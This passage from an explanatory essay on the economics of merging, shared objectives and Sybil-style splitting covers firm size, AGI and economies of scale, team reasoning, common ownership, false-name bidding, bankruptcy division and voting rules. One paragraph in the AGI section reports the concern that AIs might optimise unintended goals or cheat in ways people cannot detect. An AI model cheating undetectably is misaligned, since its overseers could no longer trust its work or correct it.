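If the outsider had kept its price at $5.50, each merged stand would have earned only $94.53. The outsider's response therefore helps the merged stands, whereas in Cournot's model it hurts them, because rivals gain by producing more when a firm cuts its output but gain by raising their prices when a firm raises its own.

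The third stand still earns more than either of the two that merge, so each owner would prefer that the other two merge. However firms compete, predicting whether a merger will be profitable requires knowing how the other firms will respond.

### Why isn't the economy one firm?

If merging all the firms in an industry is always profitable, it is puzzling that so many remain separate. Competition law explains part of this, but firms also stop growing where the law would let them continue.

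In 1937, Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy everything they need on the market. He answered that markets are costly to use, because buyers have to find out prices, negotiate and write contracts, whereas a manager can give instructions. But managing also becomes more expensive as a firm grows, so a firm expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

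Managing need not become more expensive if a manufacturer can buy its supplier and leave it alone except when stepping in would raise their total profit. The combined firm should then do at least as well as the two did separately, and the same would be true of every further purchase until only one firm was left. Oliver Williamson called this policy selective intervention and argued in 1985 that no firm can credibly promise it. If the supplier's manager receives a share of its profits, the manager may skimp on maintaining machines that now belong to the manufacturer. The manufacturer controls the accounts and can reduce the manager's share by shifting costs onto the supplier. Because both can foresee these problems, large firms have to rely on weaker incentives.

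In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart explained more precisely what a firm loses by buying another. No contract covers every eventuality, and the owner of an asset decides how to use it in the cases a contract leaves out. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, apply the theory to a café chain whose local managers can learn what their neighbourhoods like. Suppose learning this costs a manager $30,000 in time and effort and adds $50,000 to the café's profits. The manager and headquarters split equally whatever they gain by working together.

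If headquarters owns the café, the manager's knowledge is worth nothing without headquarters' cooperation. The manager gets half of the $50,000, which is less than the $30,000 cost, and so doesn't make the effort. If the manager owns the café and could earn $40,000 from the knowledge alone, the manager gets that plus half of the remaining $10,000, and the total of $45,000 makes the effort worthwhile. Ownership by headquarters therefore wastes a possible gain of $20,000. But headquarters also has investments to make, such as advertising the brand, and may make fewer of them if it doesn't own the cafés.

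Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership of two cafés is sure to be better if coordinating them multiplies the value of a manager's effort by more than 1 + 3*a*. Here *a* is the value of that effort to the manager alone, as a fraction of its value when the manager works with headquarters. If *a* is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6.

### One goal, one giant firm?

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would remove most of the limits on firm size. If all of a company's workers were AIs that sincerely tried to do what the chief executive wanted, they wouldn't shirk, hide information or compete for promotion. The company would need little monitoring and could grow much larger. This wouldn't require the AIs to have explicit utility functions, or anyone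 to calculate a weighted sum of them. Dai adds that a country might put all its productive resources under one AGI to outcompete its rivals.

A shared goal would solve the problems that Williamson, Grossman and Hart identified. A café manager who wanted only what headquarters wanted would spend $30,000 to gain $50,000, whoever owned the café, and wouldn't neglect the ovens.

Large firms also avoid a kind of waste that arises when one monopolist sells to another. Suppose one firm makes the only engine for a boat and another makes the boat, with the same $12 demand as before. The engine maker charges $6 above its cost, and the boat maker adds another $3. Together they sell 3 boats and earn $27. If they merge, the engine division can supply engines at cost. The merged firm sells 6 boats at a margin of $6 and earns $36, and buyers pay $3 less per boat. Dai counts these savings among the advantages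 of size.

But a shared goal doesn't give headquarters the knowledge it needs. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never collect all the relevant facts, because much of what people know is local, soon out of date or hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find that when the local manager can't pass such knowledge on, the manager should own the café.

They expect AI to weaken Hayek's argument by turning more local knowledge into data and letting headquarters process more of it. This trend began long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. The amount of information headquarters can process can greatly change the multiplier needed for their condition to hold. For a chain of ten cafés with an *a* of 0.2, the multiplier has to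 exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can keep track of only five cafés. If it can keep track of all ten, about 1.24 is enough.

Some limits will remain. Signals take time to travel, so a Mars rover can't wait for instructions from Earth. Rare situations leave little data to learn from. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that contracts between machines will also be incomplete, so local AIs may need control rights over assets. These are reasons to let local agents make decisions, but those agents can still share a goal. Ten copies of one AI could run ten cafés using local knowledge while all pursuing the chain's profit. Most of Hayek's argument therefore doesn't refute Dai's, though copies that can't communicate may still make conflicting choices.

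It is less certain that the AIs would share a goal. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers can't be sure what an AI is optimising, even when they chose its intended goal. AIs might also find ways to cheat that people can't detect. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistake at the same time. Hadfield and Koh compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that erased about $1 trillion of share value in 15 minutes.

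Cheaper coordination could still transform the economy quickly. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can combine or divide their capabilities. In the model, as AI lowers the cost of running an organisation, the economy suddenly shifts from many specialised firms to a few giants that operate across many industries.

AI would also make markets cheaper to use. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to search, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost. By Coase's reasoning, this would encourage firms to buy more from outside. Whether firms grow or shrink depends on whether the costs of using markets fall further than the costs of running a firm, and Dai's argument concerns only the latter.

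Dai writes that it might be most efficient for copies of one AGI to control everything. This may be true of production, but a single seller whose owner wants profit would still restrict output. In the $12 market, that would waste a quarter of the possible gains. To avoid this, the AGI would have to care about its customers as well as its owner, or the law would have to control its prices.

### Does merging only do what bargaining would do anyway?

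According to the Coase theorem, which grew out of a 1960 article by Coase, people who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the legal rights. Suppose a factory's smoke does $30 of damage to a laundry's washing, and a filter costs $20. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory will buy the filter. If the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry will pay it between $20 and $30 to install one. If the two businesses merged, their owner would also install the filter, because it would prevent $30 of damage for $20.

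As far as the outcome is concerned, merging two utility functions is the same as successful bargaining, because costless bargaining and maximising a weighted sum of the two functions both lead to the Pareto frontier.

But merging matters because bargaining is difficult. Coase's own explanation of firms depends on this, since people who could bargain without difficulty wouldn't need managers. Private information is one obstacle to bargaining, and agents that merge have to overcome it only once, when they negotiate the merger.

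The Coase theorem also does not determine who gets the gains. Merging can change who gets them without increasing efficiency. In the glove market, the four traders sell two pairs of gloves whether or not Quinn and Rosa merge, but the merger can move up to $1 from them to Sam.

Finally, the theorem requires everyone affected to take part in the bargaining, but most mergers involve only some of them. When two of Cournot's three firms merge, the total gains of buyers and sellers fall from $67.50 to $64. If all the buyers and sellers could bargain for free, they would agree to produce 12 units and share gains of $72, whether or not the two firms had merged.

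## What changes when agents stay separate but share part of an objective?

Relatives, allies and firms with the same shareholders often care about one another's results but still make their own decisions. In a simple model, each player maximises its own payoff plus a fraction *k* of the other's. The players are selfish if *k* is 0, and both maximise the sum of the two payoffs if *k* is 1.

### How much concern is enough?

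The prisoner's dilemma here has the same payoffs as before (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). If Column cooperates, Row values cooperating at 3 + 3*k* and defecting at 5, so Row cooperates only if *k* is above 2/3. If Column defects, Row values cooperating at 5*k* and defecting at 1 + *k*, so Row cooperates only if *k* is above 1/4.

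| Weight on the other's payoff | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Defect | Defect |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Above 2/3 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate 2026) gives formulas for these thresholds in any prisoner's dilemma. Each threshold is the payoff a player loses by cooperating, divided by the payoff the other player gains. If Column defects, Row loses 1 by cooperating and Column gains 4. If Column cooperates, Row loses 2 and Column gains 3.

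In the middle range, each player wants to do the opposite of the other. Suppose *k* is 1/2. One player cooperating while the other defects is an equilibrium, but each would rather be the defector. If they have no way to settle who defects, they may end up in the equilibrium where each cooperates with probability 2/3. Their original payoffs then average about 2.6, which is much better than the 1 that selfish players get but still less than 3.

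The thresholds can also come in the other order. If mutual cooperation gives each player 4.5 instead of 3, cooperating with a cooperator lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other's by 4.5, so a weight of 1/9 on the other's payoff is enough to make cooperating worthwhile. Players with weights between 1/9 and 1/4 want to match each other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Hashidate shows that in games like this, the outcome can depend more on what players believe about each other's concern than on how much concern they have.

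A weight in this range can even increase a player's original, selfish payoff. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) simulates a population whose members inherit their weights and reproduce according to their original payoffs. Selfish populations didn't last. When the payoff for defecting against a cooperator was 5, cooperation evolved once the payoff for mutual cooperation exceeded 4, which is also where the two thresholds switch order in the example. Selfishness is no longer an advantage because agents with moderate weights cooperate with one another but defect against selfish agents.

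Choosing whether to adopt the sum of both payoffs as a goal was itself a prisoner's dilemma, because a selfish player could exploit anyone who adopted it. Moderate concern for the other player avoids that problem without outside enforcement. But Salahshour and Couzin assume that everyone can see how much weight everyone else puts on others' payoffs, and an agent that could fake concern would do even better.

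### Wanting the same thing

Even players with identical objectives can fail to act as a single agent would. Suppose two friends lose each other in a town and their phones are dead. Each can wait at the café or the station. If both choose the café, they each get a payoff of 2. If both choose the station, which is cold, they each get 1. If they choose different places, they get nothing. Game theorists call this a Hi-Lo game.

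A merged agent that controlled both friends would send them to the café. As separate players, they have two equilibria, one at the café and one at the station, because each should go to the station if the other is going there. Gold and Colman (2018) point out in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that the friends' payoffs are equal in every outcome, so giving weight to each other's payoffs leaves both equilibria in place.

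*Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) reports that the overwhelming majority of people in experiments choose the better option. But standard game theory can't explain why this is rational. Assuming that the other friend is equally likely to go to either place doesn't solve the problem. On that assumption, the café is worth 1 on average and the station only 0.5, but the other friend can work this out too and will then certainly go to the café, which contradicts the assumption.

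Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden each proposed that people sometimes reason as members of a team. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the group, and does their part. If the friends reason this way, they both go to the café. In the prisoner's dilemma, a team that wants the highest total payoff picks mutual cooperation.

Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what to do when a partner is unreliable. If Row is sure that Column will defect, Row can still raise the pair's total from 2 to 5 by cooperating. In Bacharach's theory, a team reasoner cooperates and accepts a payoff of 0. In Sugden's theory, people reason as a team only if everyone gains and they have some assurance that the others will reason as a team too.

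Team reasoning works only if one combination of choices is better than all the others. In the version where defecting against a cooperator yields 7, the players couldn't use it to decide which of them should defect. It's also unclear why anyone should reason this way. Bacharach treated this as a matter of psychology, while Sugden thought people could choose team reasoning but that rationality didn't require it. Gold and Colman doubt that rationality in the usual sense can settle the matter, because it concerns how an agent should reach its goals and so presupposes who the agent is. I find this convincing, and it applies to any attempt to prove that individuals ought to see themselves as one agent.

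### One goal, different information

In a 1972 book, Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out their theory of teams, whose members share a goal but know different things. The theory treats the members' decision rules as a single plan and looks for the plan with the highest expected payoff.

Suppose two salespeople at a bakery each get one order for a cake, equally likely to be worth $20 or $40. The bakery can bake one cake at no extra cost, but a second requires $30 of overtime. Both salespeople want the bakery to make as much money as possible, and each must accept or decline their order without knowing about the other's.

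| Plan | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Both accept every order | $30.00 |
| Both accept only $40 orders | $32.50 |
| One accepts every order, the other only $40 orders | $35.00 |
| They compare orders before answering | $37.50 |

The best plan without communication gives the two salespeople different rules, although their positions are identical. They have to agree beforehand on who follows which rule, or both may accept everything and earn the bakery only $30. Based on the table, a phone call before they answer would be worth up to $2.50.

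Neither salesperson has any reason to lie on the phone, whereas a buyer and a seller with private information do. Sharing a goal therefore removes the incentive to lie, but the information still has to reach the right place in time. Merging wouldn't solve that problem either, because a single agent with two branches that can't communicate would also average at most $35.

### Copies that compete

Two agents can have the same goal, word for word, and still be rivals. Identical twins who both want the family house to stay standing agree about everything that affects it, but they are in conflict if each thinks "I want to own the house".

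Copies of a program that all want a certain forest to survive rank every outcome alike, so they form a team in Marschak and Radner's sense. If each copy instead wants money for itself, the copies have as much reason to defect against one another as strangers do. Philosophers call a goal like wanting money for oneself indexical, after words such as "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could affect the future, says that an agent that cares only about its own consumption shares that goal with no one.

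### When concern weakens threats

Concern for others can also make everyone worse off. Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish anyone who breaks one.

Suppose two sisters run a café. If one skips her shifts, she gains 4 and her sister loses 5. Her sister can then leave the business, in which case the sister who leaves gains 1 and the one who skipped shifts loses 6. If both are selfish, both turn up for work, because each knows that if she skipped shifts to gain 4, her sister would leave and she would then lose 6.

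If each sister now gives the other's payoff a weight of 1/4, leaving is worth 1 − 6/4, or −0.5, so neither will do it. Skipping shifts is still worthwhile, at 4 − 5/4, or 2.75. With no credible threat of leaving, both skip their shifts, and each ends up 1 worse off than if both had been selfish. The threat fails once the weight passes 1/6, but the sisters won't do their shifts without it until the weight passes 4/5.

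*Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment* (Povey, 2020) finds a similar pattern in a model of islanders who can throw their empty bottles into a neighbour's garden instead of walking to the bin. More altruistic islanders are less tempted to litter, but they are also less willing to punish litterers. Being punished also hurts them less, because they value the effort their punisher saves by throwing a bottle into their garden. Povey concludes that keeping the island clean generally requires an intermediate level of altruism.

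Some evidence suggests that altruists punish less. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, cite an experiment with American students in which people one standard deviation more altruistic spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishing those who contributed little to a common fund. The effect is small, and it doesn't show that altruism lowered contributions overall. In Hwang and Bowles's model, altruism can lower contributions, but only over a middle range.

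The sisters could also solve their problem with a contract that dissolves the business automatically if either skips her shifts. Concern for others is most likely to do harm when punishment happens only if somebody chooses to inflict it.

### Rival firms with the same owners

Large investment funds often own shares in firms that compete with each other. A fund that owns parts of two airlines gains little when one takes passengers from the other by cutting fares. Economists model this common ownership by assuming that each firm's managers maximise a weighted sum of its shareholders' total investment earnings.

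Suppose one fund owns 10% of each of two airlines. Each airline also has a founder who owns 10% of that airline and none of the other, and the remaining shareholders are too small to matter. A manager who gives the fund and the founder equal weight maximises the airline's own profit plus half of the rival's, because the airline's profit benefits both shareholders equally while the rival's benefits only the fund.

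The table applies this to two firms in Cournot's model, with the same $12 demand as in the merger examples.

| Weight on the rival's profit | Margin per unit | Each firm earns | Buyers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.00 | $16.00 | $32.00 |
| 1/2 | $5.14 | $17.63 | $23.51 |
| 1 | $6.00 | $18.00 | $18.00 |

If each firm gives the other's profit the same weight as its own (a weight of 1), the result is the same as if they had merged. With a weight of 1/2, they get most of the profit of a merger but remain separate companies, so a competition authority has no merger to block.

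In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu looked for this effect in American aviation. They found that fares rose on routes where common ownership of the competing airlines increased. The size of the rise implied that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. The correlation held even when they used only the ownership changes caused by two large asset managers combining, which matters because airfares are unlikely to have been the reason for that deal.

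Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone dispute the finding. Azar and colleagues' measure of common ownership combines data on who owns the airlines with the airlines' market shares on each route. Dennis and colleagues argue that the market shares produce the correlation with fares and that ownership contributes nothing. Azar and colleagues have rejected the tests behind this argument.

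A later study, *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, again finds higher fares where the same investors own more of the competing airlines, but lower fares where an airline's investors own more in other industries. A possible reason, explained in an article on the economics site VoxEU, is that what happens in one industry affects a diversified fund's holdings in others. For example, cheap flights bring guests to hotels that the fund also owns. On balance, the study associates common ownership by the three largest fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, with lower fares.

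The model's logic is sound, but the airline data don't establish how much weight managers give to their rivals' profits. A fund may want higher fares but have no practical way to get them, since it has to influence managers through votes, meetings or pay. The effect of a shared owner also depends on the owner's other holdings, so a single weight on one rival's profit may leave out too much.

### Paying for shared values

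Agents may also care about some outcome in the world beyond their own interests. Forethought calls such an outcome a moral public good if many people value it for moral reasons, as they might value ending poverty in distant countries. Everyone who cares about the outcome benefits when it happens, no matter who paid for it.

Suppose ten people have $100 each. Each values a dollar spent on their own projects at 1 and a dollar spent on protecting a rainforest at 0.2, whoever spends it. Acting alone, each spends the whole $100 on their own projects, which is worth 100 to them. If all ten agree to give everything to the forest, it gets $1,000, which is worth 200 to each of them.

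| | A person who gives | A person who keeps their money |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else gives | 20 | 100 |
| All nine others give | 200 | 280 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. Joint funding is worthwhile for any group of more than five, because each dollar a person gives then brings in at least five more from the others. In Forethought's main example, a million people value their own projects a thousand times as much as the shared good, but they still gain a thousandfold if they all switch to the shared good.

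Concern for one another could also solve the problem, and less of it is needed as the group grows. Giving a dollar costs the giver a net 0.8 and brings each other person 0.2. In a group of ten, giving is worthwhile only to someone who puts a weight above 0.44 on each other person's payoff. In a group of a hundred, the threshold falls to about 0.04. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) proves a general result of this kind for prisoner's dilemmas with many players.

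If the ten people merged into one agent with equal weights, that agent would give everything to the forest. A dollar for one founder's project adds 1 to its total, while a dollar for the forest adds 0.2 for each of the ten founders, or 2 in all. A merged agent can therefore devote itself to something that was no founder's top priority. Forethought similarly concludes that, for coordination, the content of people's shared values may matter more than how strongly they hold them.

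Separate people first have to overcome free-riding. They could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, but one mistaken or stubborn person would block it. If the contract needs only 90% of them, each person has a reason to let the others pay. Forethought models 1,000 people who can each pay $1 towards a good that would be worth $9 to each of them if the contract succeeds. In the equilibrium where everyone signs with the same probability, the contract succeeds only about a third of the time.

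People who can change their own values can also free-ride by ceasing to care about the forest before anyone proposes a deal, so that nobody expects them to pay. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely but keeping governments that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for.

Forethought also suggests that free-riding would disappear among agents who reason alike and treat their own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. Such an agent expects the others to give if it gives and to keep their money if it doesn't. But Gold and Colman note that most decision theorists consider this reasoning a mistake, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the others'.

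The argument also depends on people wanting to give more when each dollar they give achieves more. Forethought acknowledges that many people instead set aside a fixed share of their income for good causes. If each of the ten people always gives 10%, the forest gets $100 whether or not they coordinate.

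## What happens when one agent can become or pose as many?

An agent can sometimes gain by splitting into several participants in an auction, bankruptcy case or election, because it then counts more than once. If the agent only poses as several participants, computer scientists call this a Sybil attack or, in an auction, false-name bidding.

### Bidding under false names

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is a standard way to auction several goods at once. Bidders report what each combination of goods is worth to them, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each winner pays for the loss it causes the other bidders, which is the value they would have got if it had not taken part minus the value they actually get. With only one good, the winner pays the second-highest bid.

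Suppose two adjoining plots of land are for sale. The pair is worth 10 to Xavier and 8 to Yusuf, and neither has any use for a single plot. If both bid honestly, Xavier wins and pays 8. Yusuf could win by bidding more than 10, but he would then pay 10 for land worth 8 to him.

Now suppose Yusuf registers as two bidders, each offering 10 for a different plot. These bids total 20, which beats Xavier's 10, so both accounts win. Without the first account, the other bidders could get at most 10, either by Xavier taking both plots or by the second account taking one. With the first account present, the second account still gets 10. The first account therefore causes the others no loss and pays nothing, and the same is true of the second. Yusuf gets both plots for free, although Xavier values them more.

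False names can also help a bidder who would have won without them. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example in which one bidder values each of two goods at 7, and a rival values the pair at 12 but places no value on either alone. The first bidder pays 12 for both goods when bidding under one name, but a total of 10 when bidding under two.

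Yokoo and colleagues show that the VCG mechanism is safe against one bidder posing as several if a new bidder never adds more to the total value when more bidders are already present. This condition holds for identical goods if nobody values an extra unit more than the one before. Xavier's bid breaks it because he wants both plots or neither. A single bid of 6 for one plot can't beat his bid of 10 for both, but two such bids, one for each plot, can.

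Rules that stop separate bidders from colluding don't necessarily stop one bidder from splitting into several. Suppose a seller sets a fixed price and draws the winner at random from everyone willing to pay it. Colluding wouldn't help a group of bidders, but a single bidder could improve their chances by entering twice.

### Why no auction solves the problem completely

Yokoo and colleagues also prove that no auction of several goods can guarantee both that the goods go to whoever values them most and that every bidder does best by bidding honestly under one name, whatever the others do. They prove this by comparing three situations. In each, a developer values the two plots at 11 as a pair and has no use for one alone.

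1. Emma wants only the east plot and Will only the west, and each values their plot at 10. They should win, by 20 to 11. Emma should still win if her plot were worth only 1.10 to her, since 11.10 is more than 11, and she would then refuse to pay more than 1.10. So the auction can't charge her more than that when her value is 10, or she would pretend it was 1.10. The same limit applies to Will.
2. Will isn't there, and Emma values each plot at 10 and the pair at 20. She could pose as both bidders from the first situation and pay at most 2.20. To remove that temptation, the auction must charge her no more than 2.20 when she bids under one name.
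3. Emma values each plot at only 5. The developer should win, by 11 to 10. But if Emma claims to value each plot at 10, she gets both for at most 2.20, so she does better by lying.

Later auctions therefore give up some efficiency. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) describes one, called LDS, that resists false names. In simulations, it produced more value than always selling everything as a single bundle. But *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) reports an earlier result that, under reasonable conditions, no auction of *m* goods that resists false names can guarantee more than 2/(*m* + 1) of the highest possible value. That limit is two thirds for two goods and a fifth for nine.

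Gafni and colleagues suggest keeping the VCG mechanism and asking when false names are too risky to use. Suppose the two plots are identical and a third bidder offers 9 for either one. Yusuf's two accounts still win, but each now keeps the newcomer from getting a plot, so each pays 9, and he spends 18 on land worth 8 to him. With two bidders and two identical goods, honest bidding is an equilibrium if each bidder has at least a two-thirds chance of wanting only one good. With three or more bidders, no single threshold guarantees this for every distribution of values.

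With only one good for sale, the second-price auction resists false names and always gives the good to whoever values it most. But concert organisers often want fans with less money to have a chance, so they set low prices and limit the number of tickets per buyer. Touts get round the limit with multiple accounts. In *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024) prove that the second-price auction is the only method that always allocates the good, treats bidders alike, doesn't charge those who bid zero, rewards honest bidding and gives nobody a reason to add an identity. Any fairer lottery has to give up at least one of these properties.

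According to *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026), an auction in which winners pay their own bids also resists extra identities, but it gives bidders a reason to bid less than the good is worth to them. Pan and colleagues find that if adding an identity only has to be unprofitable on average when everyone else is honest, the seller can also hold a lottery among all bidders above a certain value.

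### Dividing an estate

A bankrupt company has 100 left and owes 100 to one creditor and 200 to another. The equal-awards rule gives every creditor the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they are owed, so each creditor gets 50. But the larger creditor can transfer part of its claim to subsidiaries, which then count as separate creditors.

| What the larger creditor files | Its total under equal awards | Its total under proportional division |
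|---|---|---|
| One claim of 200 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Two claims of 100 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Ten claims of 20 | 90.9 | 66.7 |

Sharing the losses equally creates the opposite temptation, to merge. Suppose three creditors are each owed 100 and the company has 150. The total loss is 150, so each creditor loses 50 and gets 50. If two of them merge their claims, there are only two creditors, and each loses 75. The merged creditor gets 125, which is 25 more than the two got separately.

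Some rules for dividing an estate among creditors reward both merging and splitting. *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (de Frutos, 1999) shows this for a rule that economists derived from the Talmud, which works like equal awards when the estate is small and like equal losses when it is large. With 400 to share and claims of 100, 200, 300 and 400, the largest creditor gets 125, but it gets 175 if it poses as two creditors with claims of 200 each. With 700 to share, the two smallest creditors can raise their total from about 167 to 200 by merging.

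Proportional division is the only rule that never rewards merging or splitting claims. In the example of the two creditors, who claim 100 and 200, a rule that doesn't reward or penalize splitting must give the larger creditor the same total if it divides its claim into two claims of 100. There are then three identical claims, so each gets a third of the estate, and the larger creditor gets two thirds. The same method works for any claims that are whole-number multiples of a common amount, and de Frutos extends it to all others by showing that a larger claim must always get more.

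Barry O'Neill first proved a theorem of this kind in *A problem of rights arbitration from the Talmud* (1982). He also assumed that the rule treats equal claims equally and is continuous at some point, and that adding a creditor with a claim of zero changes nothing. De Frutos proved the theorem without these assumptions, for rules that pay out the whole estate and never give anyone a negative amount. Even equal treatment follows, because a creditor who splits can choose which names to use and could exploit any rule that favours some names over others.

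Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, use still weaker assumptions. They only need to rule out gains when two claimants merge or one splits in two, and awards no longer have to be positive, as long as they don't vary without limit. According to Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2022), in *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, considering only merging and splitting by identical creditors is enough if all claims are rational numbers.

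The mathematics of Ju and colleagues also applies to probabilities. If combining several forecasters' probabilities must give the same result whether "rain" is treated as one outcome or as light rain and heavy rain, the natural rule is linear pooling, which averages the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling, which Lee, Kondor and Ngo use to combine agents, does not meet this requirement, so the behaviour of their merged agent can depend on how finely the outcomes are divided.

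### Extra votes

Under proportional division, an agent gains nothing by splitting a claim of 200, because the total debt stays the same. But if each participant gets one vote, an agent that becomes two participants gets two votes. For example, if a club would reject a proposal by six votes to four, one supporter could add three false members and pass it by seven to six.

Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, asked which voting rules ensure that nobody can gain by casting extra votes or by not voting. The rules can use chance but must treat all options alike. The best of them draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, it wins, and otherwise a coin toss decides between them. The only other rules that qualify sometimes ignore the votes and pick an option at random.

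With two options, a vote of 100 to 1 therefore leads to a coin toss. With three, if one voter ranks the options in the opposite order from everyone else, each has a one-third chance of winning.

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) explains much of this with a short argument about rules that don't use chance. Suppose such a rule never gives anyone a reason to vote twice or to stay home, and a voter casts the same ballot twice. The second ballot can't lead to a result the voter prefers, because that would be a reason to cast it. It also can't lead to a worse one, because a real second voter with the same preferences would then do better by staying home. If voters are never indifferent between options, the second ballot must therefore change nothing. A vote of 99 to 1 then has to give the same result as a vote of 1 to 1, which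 a rule that treats both options alike can't settle without chance.

More is possible when voters choose which items to include from a list, and wanting one item doesn't depend on which others are included. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a 2024 result that a rule can then adopt each item either if at least one voter wants it or only if all do. Extra votes don't help under these rules, but one voter can force an item through under the first and block it under the second.

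### Joining electorates and adding utilities

The mathematician Peyton Young studied what should happen when two groups of voters combine. A voting rule satisfies reinforcement if, whenever two electorates choose the same option, they also choose it when they vote together. If there are ties, the combined electorate should choose the options that were among the winners in both.

Majority comparisons can fail this test. Suppose a company's first office has six partners, two with each of these rankings: Amsterdam, Berlin, Copenhagen; Berlin, Copenhagen, Amsterdam; and Copenhagen, Amsterdam, Berlin. The three cities are in identical positions, so they tie. In a second office, two partners rank the cities Berlin, Amsterdam, Copenhagen, and one ranks them Amsterdam, Berlin, Copenhagen, so Berlin beats both other cities. Reinforcement therefore requires Berlin to win when all nine vote together.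 But in the combined vote, Amsterdam beats Berlin and Copenhagen by five to four each.

A points system such as the Borda count avoids this problem. With two points for a first place and one for a second, each city gets six points in the first office. Berlin beats Amsterdam five to four in the second office, and so 11 to 10 overall. Young proved in 1975 that points systems are the only rules that satisfy reinforcement, treat all voters alike and all options alike, and meet a continuity condition.

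Reinforcement is incompatible with ignoring duplicate votes. Suppose one electorate has one voter for A and one for B, so the options tie, and a second electorate has a single voter, who wants A. Reinforcement requires A to win when the electorates combine. But if duplicates don't count, two votes for A and one for B must give the same result as one vote each, which is a tie. So a rule that satisfies reinforcement has to count duplicate votes, and an agent that can become or pose as several voters can exploit it.

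A sum of utilities has the same weakness. Suppose one project is worth 10 to Alice and nothing to Bob, and another is worth 15 to Bob and nothing to Alice. An agent that adds their utilities chooses Bob's project. If Alice first makes a copy of herself that benefits from her project as much as she does, her project is worth 20 and wins. Averaging the utilities doesn't help, because it divides both totals by three.

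If Alice instead becomes two agents who each value her project at 5, the total is still 10 and the group's choice doesn't change. Ju and colleagues prove more generally that when a group chooses the project with the highest total value, its members can't gain by shifting their valuations among themselves, as long as the total for each project stays the same. A weighted sum of utilities is therefore safe against splitting if copies share their original's weight, but not if each copy gets a full weight.

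### Making extra identities expensive

Conitzer's result assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose that each one costs a fraction *c* of what winning is worth to the voter. The cost might be the effort of opening another e-mail account. The best rule for two options then elects the leading option with probability

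½ + *c* × (size of the lead)

or with certainty once this reaches 1 or the vote is unanimous. If *c* is 0.15, a lead of one vote gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of four makes it certain. An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most 15 percentage points, which is no more than it costs.

In a large electorate, most leads are big enough to settle the result, so this rule nearly always elects the majority's choice. But if copying costs little, a small lead barely raises an option's chance of winning. For example, when an extra vote costs a thousandth of what winning is worth, an option needs a lead of 500 votes to be certain of winning.

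The rule also fails if voters share the cost. With two votes on each side and *c* at 0.15, two allies can each cast one more vote and raise their chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Each gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer find the best rule that prevents this, but it is much less responsive to votes. If *c* is 0.1 and each voter is between one third and two thirds likely to favour a given option, the minority's choice wins at least 40% of the time as the electorate grows. Copies that want the same result are allies, so a cost that would deter a single voter may not deter them.

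Another approach is to count something that agents can't create by splitting. A shareholder with 100 shares has 100 votes whether the shares are in one account or ten. *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for an auction in which bidders have limited budgets. The price rises gradually, and a bidder secures part of the supply whenever the other bidders no longer want all of it. A bidder can't gain by splitting into any number of identities, as long as the budgets those identities declare don't add up to more than the bidder's real budget.

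A blockchain exchange can enforce this condition by making bidders deposit the money in advance. The condition matters because Zhang and colleagues also prove that if traders on such an exchange can overstate their budgets, no deterministic rule can both reward honesty and achieve even a weak form of efficiency. Deposits suit a market, where people expect to pay for what they get, but in an election, tying votes to money would give the rich more votes.

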